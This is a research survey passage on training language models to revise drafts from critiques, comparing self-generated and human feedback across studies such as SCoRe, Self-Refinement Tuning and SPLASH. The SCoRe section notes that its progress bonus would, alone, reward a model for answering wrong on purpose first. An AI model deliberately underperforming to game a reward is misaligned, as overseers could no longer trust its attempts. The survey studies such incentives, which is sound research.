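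Training can change how a model responds to feedback. Jiang and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B tended to leave the length of a text almost unchanged when the program's feedback was to delete words. After tuning, Llama's edits came much closer to the requested change. Qwen made fewer edits that increased the error, but it also left the length unchanged more often. The two companies' training differed in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which part mattered. It does show that training a model to follow instructions doesn't reliably teach it to carry out corrections.

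In an older experiment, Saunders and colleagues trained a corrector using human critiques. They paid annotators to criticise summaries and then improve them to address each criticism. The training data included more than 14,000 of these improved summaries. The researchers trained one model on all the tasks together and removed the critique from half of the improvement examples.

They then tested the model with critiques it had written itself. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only if the model wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful. Small models gained nothing from either kind of revision. Even for the largest models, the critiques may not have been worth the extra computing. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well, though the results were noisy.

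The model's critiques could be trivial. For a randomly chosen summary of a politician's views on human rights, all five of its critiques were about the spelling of "principals". Annotators rated human critiques as helpful considerably more often than the model's, which suggests human critiques might have led to better revisions.

Saunders and colleagues didn't test whether training on a model's own feedback helps it act on human critiques. In their refinement experiments they did the reverse, training the model on human critiques and then giving it only its own. They used human critiques at test time only in a separate experiment, where the critiques helped other annotators compare summaries more accurately. Critiques from the model brought a smaller improvement, within the margin of error.

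The missing test could use the data they already collected, which include 1,823 refinement examples set aside for testing. That is more than the 1,225 drafts needed to detect 8 points of transfer under the earlier assumptions, but many of the examples concern the same summary or passage, so they provide less information than 1,823 separate drafts would. Today's models could probably also fix many of these 2022 summaries without help. A laboratory would still need a reliable way to score the revisions, but it could start without paying for new critiques.

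## What do models learn when they are trained on their own feedback?

Saunders and colleagues trained on human critiques because they could pay people to write thousands of them. Most later researchers have had models write the training text. What a corrector learns from that text depends on the loss, a measure of error that training lowers, or on the reward, which training raises. If the corrector can score just as well by ignoring the critique, training does not push it to get better at using critiques, whether people or models write them.

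What models learn from their own feedback differs a good deal across three training designs from 2022 to 2024. None of the studies gave a trained model critiques from people, so the results show what the training rewarded but not whether it helps models act on human critiques. The models are also far weaker than current ones, so the comparisons within each study matter more than the scores.

### Pairing worse drafts with better ones

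Welleck and colleagues trained their corrector on pairs of worse and better drafts. In arithmetic the drafts were short programs, which scored 1 if they gave the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the chance of choosing a pair for training was proportional to

exp(α(v(y′) − v(y)) + β s(y, y′)).

Here v is the score, s measures how similar the two programs are, and α and β set how much each consideration counts. The loss on a chosen pair was

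−log p(y′ | x, y, f),

which is low when the corrector considers the better program likely. The corrector's own revisions then joined the pool of drafts for the next round.

In one problem, Jennifer grooms two dogs for 20 minutes each every day, and the task is to find how many hours she spends grooming them in 30 days. The draft gave the answer in minutes, and the corrector added a line dividing it by 60. In the main experiments the feedback f was empty, so the loss rewarded the corrector for finding and fixing faults using only the task and the draft.

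For the tasks with required words and offensive text, the researchers derived the training comments (f) from the better version. Each comment named either the required words that only the better version had or the offensive attribute that fell most between the two versions. The comment therefore described the change that the corrector had to imitate. Using it lowered the loss, because the corrector would otherwise have had to guess among several possible changes. But following a fixed phrase like "adding constraint word: read" is much easier than understanding what a person types.

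In arithmetic, GPT-3's hint was just "Correct" if the program was already right. This verdict seems to account for most of the 7.5 points that hints added when the corrector revised every program. When the corrector revised only the wrong programs, and so didn't need the verdict, hints added only 2.6 points, raising accuracy from 79.8% to 82.4%.

### Rewarding the second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used no written critiques in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model answers a problem, reads a fixed instruction and answers again. Whether the first answer is right or wrong, the instruction says that there might be an error and asks the model to correct any error.

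Before training, this instruction made the model's answers worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of math problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Training a single model on pairs, much as Welleck and colleagues did, helped only a little. That model solved 52.4% on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second.

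Kumar and colleagues found two reasons for this, one of which was distribution shift. The training pairs contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's drafts and worse at correcting its own.

The other reason was what they call behaviour collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by improving a poor first answer, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, which teaches it nothing about revision. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts also led to the same collapse. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

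SCoRe works against the collapse in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from the original model's, so the gains have to come from revising. Stage II rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, for a total of

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reran the method as a baseline, set α to 10. At that setting, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn nothing, and a right answer followed by a wrong one costs 9. Taken alone, this would favour getting the first answer wrong on purpose. A milder penalty for drifting from the original model presumably discourages that, and in math the first answers improved.

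After training, Gemini solved 60.0% of the problems on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Training turned an 11.2-point loss between attempts into a 4.4-point gain, and nearly all of this improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of the problems, down from 15.8%. It corrected a wrong answer on 5.8%, up from 4.6%, though it had fewer wrong answers left to correct. Corrections mattered more in programming, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. They rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of the problems.

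None of this could teach the model to use the content of a critique, because the instruction contained no information about the draft.

The programming results also show that fixed drafts, which a direct test of transfer would use, can hide differences in how well models revise their own work. Training on pairs raised the model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost level with SCoRe's 60.6%. But when each model revised its own programs, the one trained on pairs lost 1.8 points between attempts, while the SCoRe model gained 12.2.

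Later results with SCoRe are mixed. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it on two open models and ten benchmarks. The average score fell from 55.9 to 48.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 60.9 to 64.0 for Qwen3-8B. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning didn't produce self-correction in Korean when the models couldn't already reason well enough in the language.

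Han and colleagues' own method relies even less on critiques. Their model revises its reasoning while it is still writing, and earns a bonus if its answer is better than the ones it usually gives without revising. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) does use outside information, training a model to repair failing programs from their error messages, but those messages come from software rather than people.

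### Imitating a critic

Written critiques are central to Self-Refinement Tuning, the method of Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*. In its first stage, a small open model answered 25,000 requests. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, listed the weaknesses of each answer, suggested changes, gave a score and wrote an improved version. After discarding faulty examples, the researchers trained models to reproduce the whole sequence of draft, critique and revision. The loss splits into three terms:

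−log p(y, f, y′ | x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(f | x, y) − log p(y′ | x, y, f).

The term for y trains the model to write the draft, including its faults, and the term for f trains it to write GPT-4 Turbo's critique. Only the term for y′ involves using a critique. It falls if the model uses f, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote its revisions to carry out its own suggestions. If GPT-4 Turbo suggested adding an example, its revision probably contains one.

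In the second stage, the trained model drafted, criticised and revised answers to 75,000 new requests without GPT-4 Turbo's help. Hu and colleagues kept the cases where the model scored its revision above its draft, and trained the model to prefer the revision. The training examples no longer included the critique, so a model could ignore critiques without increasing the loss.

The results were good for their time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to general requests, the largest model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.6% to 20.2% after the first stage and 25.8% after the second. Its answers also became about 70% longer, which may have led the judge to favor them.

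Training on the critiques seems to have helped. On an easier version of the benchmark, a 13-billion-parameter model started at 78.9% and reached 84.2% after training on the revisions alone, or 88.7% when the training included the critiques. But the model trained on critiques also writes its own critique before revising, so the extra 4.5 points could come from looking for faults first, without any improvement in following someone else's comments.

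The study's only human data is a public collection of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The smallest model's scores agreed with 74.4% of a sample of 500 choices after the first stage, but with only 68.2% after it was trained on its own feedback. Agreement fell by about 3 percentage points for the middle model and hardly changed for the largest. Self-generated feedback may therefore have made the two smaller models worse at judging what people want.

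*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains the critic rather than the reviser, and rewards it according to the share of revisions that a judge prefers to the original draft. This could produce critiques that suit a particular reviser, but it doesn't make the reviser better at using critiques written by people.

### When the critique adds nothing

When a model criticises its own draft, everything in the critique follows from x, y and chance. Write c for the correct revision. In the terms of information theory,

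I(c; f | x, y) = 0,

meaning that f contains no information about c beyond what x and y already contain. This quantity is also the most that reading f could reduce the average loss when the corrector has to predict c. If it is zero, the best corrector of the form p(y′ | x, y) does as well as the best one that reads the critique.

An outside comment can give the corrector information it doesn't already have. In the earlier bridge example, a person asked for the year the bridge reopened, 2011, rather than the year it opened, 1998. Without that comment, a corrector might give 2011 a 5% chance of being the year the person wants, for a loss of −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. A corrector that reads the comment and gives 2011 a 95% chance has a loss of about 0.07 bits. Training on many such drafts would strongly reward reading the comments. A model that writes its own critiques can't produce drafts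 like this, because it has no information that the person cares about the reopening. Its critique can only point out that the article says 1998, which the corrector could have looked up.

Tayal and colleagues call circularity the main challenge for self-critique. They point out that if an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback can't identify what is missing.

Although a corrector can ignore f without a penalty, it won't necessarily do so. A model that could already follow comments might keep that ability if training neither rewards nor punishes it. The main danger may be critiques that are often wrong. If a model's critiques regularly find fault with correct answers, rewarding the final answer teaches the model to discount them, and it might then discount a person's better critiques too.

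The equation also doesn't account for the work of analyzing the draft. Strictly, it holds for GPT-4 Turbo's critiques too, since GPT-4 Turbo was given only the request and the draft. But a weaker model still gains from reading those critiques because it can't do the same analysis internally. Even a model's own critique may help as working notes.

The equation also concerns the correct revision, whereas Hu and colleagues' first stage trained models to imitate a particular revision. Many different revisions can improve an essay. The critique indicates which one GPT-4 Turbo then wrote, so it lowers the loss even if it contains no new information about what makes a good essay. Of the arrangements discussed so far, training a model to imitate a critic's own revisions most clearly rewards following open-ended written comments. Rewarding only the final answer gives the least reward for following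 them, unless the critic has information the corrector lacks, as the simulated teacher did in Klissarov and colleagues' experiments.

None of these studies checked whether a corrector had stopped using critiques after being trained on its own critiques. Swapping the critiques between drafts, as Elgohary and colleagues did with human comments, would test this with little effort.

### Skills that any critique requires

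Training on self-generated feedback could still help a model act on human critiques, because some of the work is the same for any critique. The model has to find the fault, fix it and leave everything else unchanged, and self-revision gives it practice at all three.

Some evidence suggests that such skills carry over to new drafts. Welleck and colleagues trained a corrector on drafts from a small model, then had it revise wrong answers from a version of GPT-3. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.9%, close to the 92.8% achieved by a corrector trained on GPT-3's own drafts. Jiang and colleagues found that models can fail to make a correction even when the feedback states it exactly, so more practice at editing might well help.

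But better self-revision doesn't always raise the feedback gain. Suppose a model finds the fault in a draft unaided with probability L, and repairs a fault it has found with probability E. Suppose also that a human critique always identifies the fault. The model then succeeds with probability LE without the critique and E with it, so its feedback gain is

G = E(1 − L).

If L and E both start at 50%, the gain is 25 points. If training raises E to 70%, the gain grows to 35 points, and the model has become better at using human critiques. If training raises L to 80%, the gain shrinks to 10 points, because the model now finds most of the faults a person would have pointed out. If training does both, the gain is 14 points. The model gets better at revising in all three cases, but transfer occurs only when training improves editing alone.

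This is a simplification, since real critiques are sometimes vague or wrong and often include instructions for fixing the fault. Still, it suggests looking for transfer on drafts whose faults the model can't find by itself.

In math, SCoRe improved the model most at preserving right answers, which is useful when a person wants one thing changed and the rest left alone. The model learned to keep right answers after reading an instruction that said there might be an error, and a user's complaint can sound much like that instruction. If the model has learned that such hints mean little, it might reject mistaken complaints more reliably but also resist some justified ones. Kumar and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

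### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. The benchmark inserts an identical error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the error is the answer 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

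A blind spot of 0% means the model recovers equally well from both, and a blind spot of 100% means it never recovers from its own. The average across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

A model that is good at correcting other people's errors is therefore not automatically good at correcting its own. It often has the knowledge it needs, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also shifted Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when the user makes the error. On school math problems, this raised the model's rate of recovery from its own errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

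Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that mark a change of mind, like "wait" or "however". In one dataset of reasoning traces, the typical example contains 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short traces cut its blind spot by 76%. This reduction came from supervised fine-tuning, although *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, with producing usable self-correction.

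The training also affected how the model handled errors in the user's message. The next table shows how often each version of the model reached the right answer. DeepSeek trained the version in the last column from the same base model, using about 600,000 reasoning traces.

| Test and source of the error | Llama 3.1 8B | After 5,306 traces | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, model's error | 13.6% | 61.9% | 46.2% |
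| Trivial questions, user's error | 79.7% | 67.8% | 90.6% |
| School math, model's error | 1.9% | 36.3% | 59.9% |
| School math, user's error | 65.2% | 55.6% | 69.2% |
| Harder math, model's error | 2.0% | 23.2% | 48.9% |
| Harder math, user's error | 18.1% | 29.5% | 49.1% |

After the small training run, the model was much better at correcting its own errors on all three tests. It was about 10 to 12 points worse at correcting the user's errors on two of them and 11 points better on the third. On the two tests where it got worse, this decline explains part of the fall in the blind spot. On school math, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, but it would have fallen only to 44% if the model had stayed as good at correcting the user's errors.

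The differences are too large to be sampling error, but they come from a single training run, and fine-tuning on short traces may have damaged the model in other ways. DeepSeek's much larger run improved both abilities on every test, but it probably also taught the model more mathematics, so it isn't clean evidence that practice at self-correction transfers. Models that practice correcting themselves can evidently get either better or worse at handling errors from outside.

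In Tsui's benchmark, the user gives a wrong answer rather than a critique, and the model has to disagree with it. This is closer to rejecting a mistaken critique than to acting on a good one. The benchmark also uses inserted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing the remaining errors to the user was not enough for the models to catch them, and a critique would probably have had to give the models new information.

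In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's private reasoning and repeated it word for word, labelled as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the model's memory. Models then named and rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, depending on the model and task. The rise was significant in 10 of 12 settings. Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning barely helped. But final answers changed little, because the models had often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

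Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards models for responding to outside text much more than for treating their own reasoning as something to correct. In Self-Refinement Tuning, the critique is part of the model's own output, while a person's critique arrives in a user message. A corrector that learns to follow critiques in its own output may not follow identically worded ones in a user message. Researchers could test this without collecting human critiques by training two correctors on the same self-generated feedback, one with the critiques in its own output and the other with them in user messages.

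## How do human critiques differ from the feedback that models write?

In the bridge example, a person typed "wrong year" where a model wrote two hundred words. The two critiques differ most obviously in wording (length, tone and structure). Human and model critiques can also differ in content (which faults they name and whether they offer a fix) and in accuracy (whether they are wrong or overlook something). Finally, they differ in selection, because people choose which drafts to comment on, while a model that writes training data usually comments on every draft it receives.

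To see what each difference means for a corrector, split the critique f into a message m, the claims it makes about the draft, and the words w that express them. The probability of meeting a particular task, draft and critique is then

p(x, y, m, w) = p(x, y) × p(m | x, y) × p(w | m, x, y).

Selection changes p(x, y), content and accuracy change p(m | x, y), and wording changes p(w | m, x, y). A corrector that responds to the message however it is phrased loses nothing when only the wording changes, and a corrector could probably get used to an unfamiliar style with a little practice. But getting used to a style can't supply a claim that the critique leaves out. Wording and content aren't perfectly separate, since an angry tone can show which fault matters most.

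### Wording and tone

Research on simulated users provides the most detailed measurements of wording. These measurements cover everything a user types, including first requests and answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about critiques.

In *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), a model played someone searching for information in a conversation. Its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for human-written ones. A classifier trained to tell them apart reached an AUC of 0.88, which means it has an 88% chance of scoring a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random human one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The organisers of a research competition wrote the human messages, so these are only a stand-in for messages from real users.

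Shortening the simulator's messages was easy but didn't make them realistic. When the prompt included examples of real messages, the simulator's average fell to 12.3 words, yet a classifier could still distinguish its messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.94. The requests themselves still differed. On a set of hard searches, real users' messages found something relevant 14% of the time, compared with 57% for the default simulator's messages on the same turns. This made the search system look better than it was, and cutting the simulator's messages to a realistic length removed only about half of that overestimate. Only retraining the simulator on real messages brought the AUC down to chance and left no detectable overestimate. The apparent difference in style was therefore partly a difference in content, and the same could be true of critiques.

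Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators. Both groups played customers dealing with an automated airline or retail agent, on the same 165 tasks. The User-Sim Index measures how closely simulators match people by averaging six scores, four for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for the ratings customers give afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, where 100 is a perfect match, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

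Models that simulated users were more cooperative than real people. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators tended to give all the details at once, and when the agent did badly they were more likely to try another approach than to complain. Most general-purpose simulators therefore made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators.

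The models were also too positive. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1 and found that it rated the agent much higher than people did on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. This positivity could affect which faults a model names as well as its tone, because a model that rates a stilted answer as natural won't criticise it for being stilted.

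These results have limits. Zhou and colleagues identified complaints by matching words across whole conversations, so some may have been unrelated to an agent's mistake. The participants were role-playing, and most were English speakers in the United States. The gap may be hard to close with instructions. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5 mini's prompt to reflect their findings, some of the model's habits became more human, but the model's index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

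### Which faults a critique names

*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model critiques of 1,227 photographs from a Reddit photography forum. It uses the three most upvoted human critiques of each photograph and critiques of the same photographs by nine models. The human critiques were shorter, averaging 54 words. When the models were asked for 50 to 150 words, their averages ranged from 101 to 151. With no limit, two of the strongest models wrote about 380 words.

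The models' critiques also mentioned more subjects. The researchers searched each critique for seven subjects, such as composition, lighting and mood. The published rates add up to an average of 1.8 subjects per critique for people and 4.9 for Gemma 4 31B. When the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, Gemma averaged 49 words, slightly fewer than people, but still mentioned 3.6 subjects. Length therefore explains only part of the difference. The true gap is probably smaller, because the search missed more in people's critiques, which were less technical.

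A corrector can learn from what a critic chooses to mention. A person who mentions only a tilted horizon implies that the rest can wait. A model that comments on five subjects leaves the corrector to work out which one matters. A corrector trained on such lists might learn to change a little of everything, as it does in the bridge example, where it fails by trimming the ending and leaving the wrong date.

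Two annotators rated how similar the model and human critiques were in substance, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.59, between "mostly different" and "half similar". But people also disagree with each other. On a measure of shared wording, human critiques of the same photo were no more similar to each other than to Gemma's, so the low rating doesn't show that models miss what people see. The models repeated themselves more when they criticised the same photo three times, so a corrector trained on one model's critiques may learn from a narrower range of complaints.

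Scientific reviews allow a stricter test, because authors reply to them. In *GoodPoint*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) identified the points in reviews of 943 papers that several human reviewers had raised and the authors had accepted and promised to address. They then sampled five comments per paper from each model. Only 13% of GPT-5.2's comments matched one of these points. The other 87% weren't necessarily wrong, since a valid criticism that only one reviewer made wouldn't count. Training can change which faults a model names. After Qwen3-8B learned from human reviews that authors had accepted, its share of matching comments doubled from 6.9% to 13.8%. However, that method needs human critiques, which most laboratories are trying to do without.

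People and models also use comments for different purposes. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations about specific changes to software. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers also asked why the author had done something, discussed tests and explained how the project worked. The AI reviewers named a weakness and proposed a fix in the same comment more often than people did. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), a similar study of scientific reviews, finds that a human and a model can raise much the same issue, but one uses it to support a criticism and the other to guide a revision.

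A question such as "why do we need this loop?" may be a request for an explanation or a hint that the loop should be removed. A corrector trained only on faults paired with fixes gets no practice in distinguishing the two.

A comment helps more when it includes the fix, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with planted faults. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained one critic to mark only the location of a factual error in a summary and another to add the reason and a suggested correction. On one set of summaries, Llama 3 8B's revisions gained 0.39 points on a five-point accuracy scale with the fuller feedback and 0.19 with the location alone. In the MINT benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's written comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.1 percentage points, while only a good-or-bad verdict at each step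 raised it by 2.7. A corrector trained on full explanations therefore has less information to work with when a user says only that something is wrong, and training it on short messages would not supply what is missing.

### Missed faults and invented ones

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how often models find the errors that people find. They used summaries in which annotators had explained why particular sentences contradicted the source. For each of these sentences, GPT-4 judged whether a model's feedback described the same error, a different error or no error. In some runs, a separate program first picked out suspicious sentences, and the model giving feedback saw only those.

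| Critic | Same error | Different error | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every sentence | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4, suspicious sentences only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, every sentence | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, suspicious sentences only | 58% | 6% | 36% |

When GPT-4 checked every sentence and reported an error, the error matched the one the person had described in 93% of cases (76 out of 82). GPT-4 differed from people mainly by overlooking some errors, and the smaller model overlooked more. The smaller model's 99% figure reflects a training failure. It trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences and learned to approve almost everything.

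These figures probably give a favorable picture of the models' feedback. GPT-4 judged the matches, including those for its own feedback. The comparison also starts from errors that people found, so it can't measure how often a model flags a correct sentence as wrong. Finally, contradicting a source is a fairly objective fault, and agreement would probably be lower for a dull opening or an unconvincing argument.

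Work on computer code shows that human critics miss faults too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise programs and compared it with paid reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught fewer of the bugs planted by other contractors than the model did. On naturally occurring bugs, annotators preferred the model's critique 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing fewer comments, and then to gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

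The model, by contrast, sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist or focused on trivial ones. Longer critiques contained more real problems but also more false ones. When reviewers edited the model's critiques, they contained fewer invented bugs. A corrector trained on model critiques would therefore need to learn to ignore some of the reported problems. With a careful human reviewer's critique, it would more often need to fix the problems named and look for related ones that the reviewer didn't mention.

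In the software projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Differences in accuracy may explain part of this gap, but developers can also ignore a program more easily than a colleague. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment.

Models also differ greatly in how useful their feedback is. In MINT, feedback from GPT-4 raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.2 points, while feedback from the chat version of Llama 2 70B lowered it by 14.0. Results with one model's feedback may therefore be a poor guide to results with another's.

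### When people comment at all

Paid annotators criticise the drafts researchers give them, while users choose when to comment. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

That sample makes feedback look more common than it is, because most of the conversations came from a collection that earlier researchers had labelled for feedback. Liu and colleagues also count a rephrased request as feedback even if it never mentions a fault. Their finding and that of *Feedback by Design* (2026) can therefore both be true, although the latter notes that only a minority of users' messages contain explicit corrections and that users rarely write detailed ones.

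The conversations that attract feedback aren't typical either. In one of the two collections, from a site where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to complaints were slightly less clear and specific than average. Some of the praise there came from users who had persuaded a model to answer a harmful request. In the other collection, where people used a chatbot for everyday tasks, complaints followed requests of ordinary quality. Liu and colleagues also checked whether complaints were mostly about refusals, but refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints.

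Users choose which drafts to comment on, so the fact that they commented can itself be evidence of a fault. Suppose half of a model's drafts contain a serious fault, and users comment on 60% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100 drafts, they comment on 30 faulty ones and 2.5 sound ones, so a draft with a comment has a 92% chance of being faulty. A model told to criticise every draft comments on all 100, so a draft with a comment still has only a 50% chance of being faulty. A corrector trained on that model's critiques would be right not to treat a comment's presence as evidence of a fault. If it treated users' comments the same way, it would give them too little weight.

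Critiques from paid annotators don't fully solve this problem. If annotators have to comment on every draft, their critiques resemble a model's in this respect, though the wording and content may be human. A test based on such critiques could miss a failure that appears only with users who comment by choice.

### The evidence that the two are much alike

MINT provides the main opposing evidence. Wang and colleagues took 113 unfinished attempts by eight models, each stopped at a random turn. The attempts were at reasoning problems, programming problems and household tasks simulated in text. For each attempt, one of two annotators wrote a comment as if talking to ChatGPT, and two other people compared it with GPT-4's comment at the same point.

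| | GPT-4's comment | Human comment | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful | 54.9% | 8.8% | 36.3% |
| More human-like | 22.1% | 8.0% | 69.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to distinguish human feedback from GPT-4's in 92% of cases. That figure combines ties with cases where annotators saw a difference but thought GPT-4 sounded more human. The annotators judged how closely the language resembled human writing, not whether the two comments named the same fault.

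Annotators found GPT-4's comments more helpful over half the time, yet GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either kind of comment. The difference was one task out of 113, but this result is imprecise. The margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points if the two sets of outcomes were independent, though using the same tasks for both should narrow it.

MINT's design also removed several of the differences described above. The annotators had to comment at the chosen turn, so they did not select when to comment. The tasks had checkable answers, which left little room for private preferences about what to fix. Only two people wrote the human comments, so their habits could have shaped the whole comparison. MINT is good evidence that a capable model can replace a cooperative annotator on problems like these, at least when the corrector has no special training on either kind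 of comment. It is much weaker evidence that a model can replace an impatient user with an unstated preference.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They warn that GPT-4 may not cover everything real users would say, particularly in tasks such as policy-making that depend on human values. They also note that their success rates don't penalise a model for guessing repeatedly, and that they didn't train any model on the feedback.

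### Post-training and the use of feedback

MINT also shows that training can weaken a model's use of feedback even when the feedback stays the same. Wang and colleagues compared how models used feedback written by GPT-4 before and after post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. CodeLLaMA and Lemur received instruction tuning, while Llama 2 also learned from human preferences between answers.

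| Model | Feedback gain before | Feedback gain after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA 7B | 11.9 points | 17.2 points |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | 13.5 points | 7.8 points |
| CodeLLaMA 34B | 14.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.9 points | 8.7 points |
| Lemur 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 points |

The gain from feedback fell in six of the seven cases, although for Llama 2 70B and Lemur the change was too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues count Lemur as an exception because its success rate with feedback rose from 33.8% to 43.7%. But its success rate without feedback rose even more, so it got better at the tasks but not at using comments. Vicuna 7B, which other researchers made by training Llama 2 7B on people's conversations with ChatGPT, is a clearer exception. It gained 9.0 points from feedback, compared with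 4.9 for Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues suspect that practice with long conversations helped, but the 13B version of Vicuna gained only 2.1 points, compared with 8.7 for the model it was built from.

Formatting errors caused some of these losses. After instruction tuning, CodeLLaMA 34B put the wrong marker around its code on every programming task, despite instructions to use another. It solved 2.2% of those tasks without feedback and 3.7% with it, compared with 18.4% and 30.1% for the original model. Vicuna added stray backslashes that broke its programs, which it had apparently learned to do from its training data. A model can understand a comment and still fail because of an error like this, so the fall in the gain overstates how much these models had lost the ability to use feedback.

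## Can simulated feedback replace human feedback in training a corrector?

To learn whether simulated comments can replace human ones in training, researchers must train a corrector on simulated comments and test it on human ones. Yan and colleagues did this in 2023 with programs that translate questions into database queries. Their models are small by current standards. Every run also used human comments in some way, so the experiment shows how well simulated comments can supplement a limited supply of human ones, but not whether simulated comments alone are enough.

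### A collection of human corrections

Many databases answer only queries written in SQL, a formal language that most people who need the data can't write. A program called a parser can translate their questions into SQL, but it makes mistakes. One question in SPLASH, a dataset Elgohary and colleagues built in 2020, is a request for every location with "film" in its name. The parser's query finds the right locations but returns their addresses. An annotator replied, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations," and the corrected query returns the names.

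The annotators didn't know SQL either. A program described each query to them in plain English, and they commented on the description. Ten people wrote the comments and another group paraphrased them, which brought the collection to 9,314 examples. The wrong queries are real mistakes by a parser called Seq2Struct. A program can score a revised query by comparing it with the correct one, so no judge is needed.

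The test set has 962 examples but only 325 different wrong queries. Of 200 sampled comments, 81.5% described the whole correction, 13.5% described part of it and 5% only restated the question. For a question about races held between 2009 and 2011, the parser searched for circuits with a latitude between 2009 and 2011, and the annotator wrote only, "You should use races table."

### Comments from templates

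A year later, *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) added 50,000 synthetic examples to this data. A program made up to four random edits to a correct query, introducing errors, and filled in a template comment explaining how to undo each edit. For instance, if the program had deleted a limit on the number of results, the comment said that only the top few rows were needed. The researchers based the templates on the mistakes and comments in SPLASH, so the synthetic feedback still depends partly on human feedback.

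They trained a corrector on the synthetic examples first and then on the human comments, which worked better than mixing the two. The next table shows how many of the wrong queries in the SPLASH test set each version fixed. The results in the column without comments come from a separate model trained without any.

| Training data | Without comments | With human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | not reported | 35.01% |
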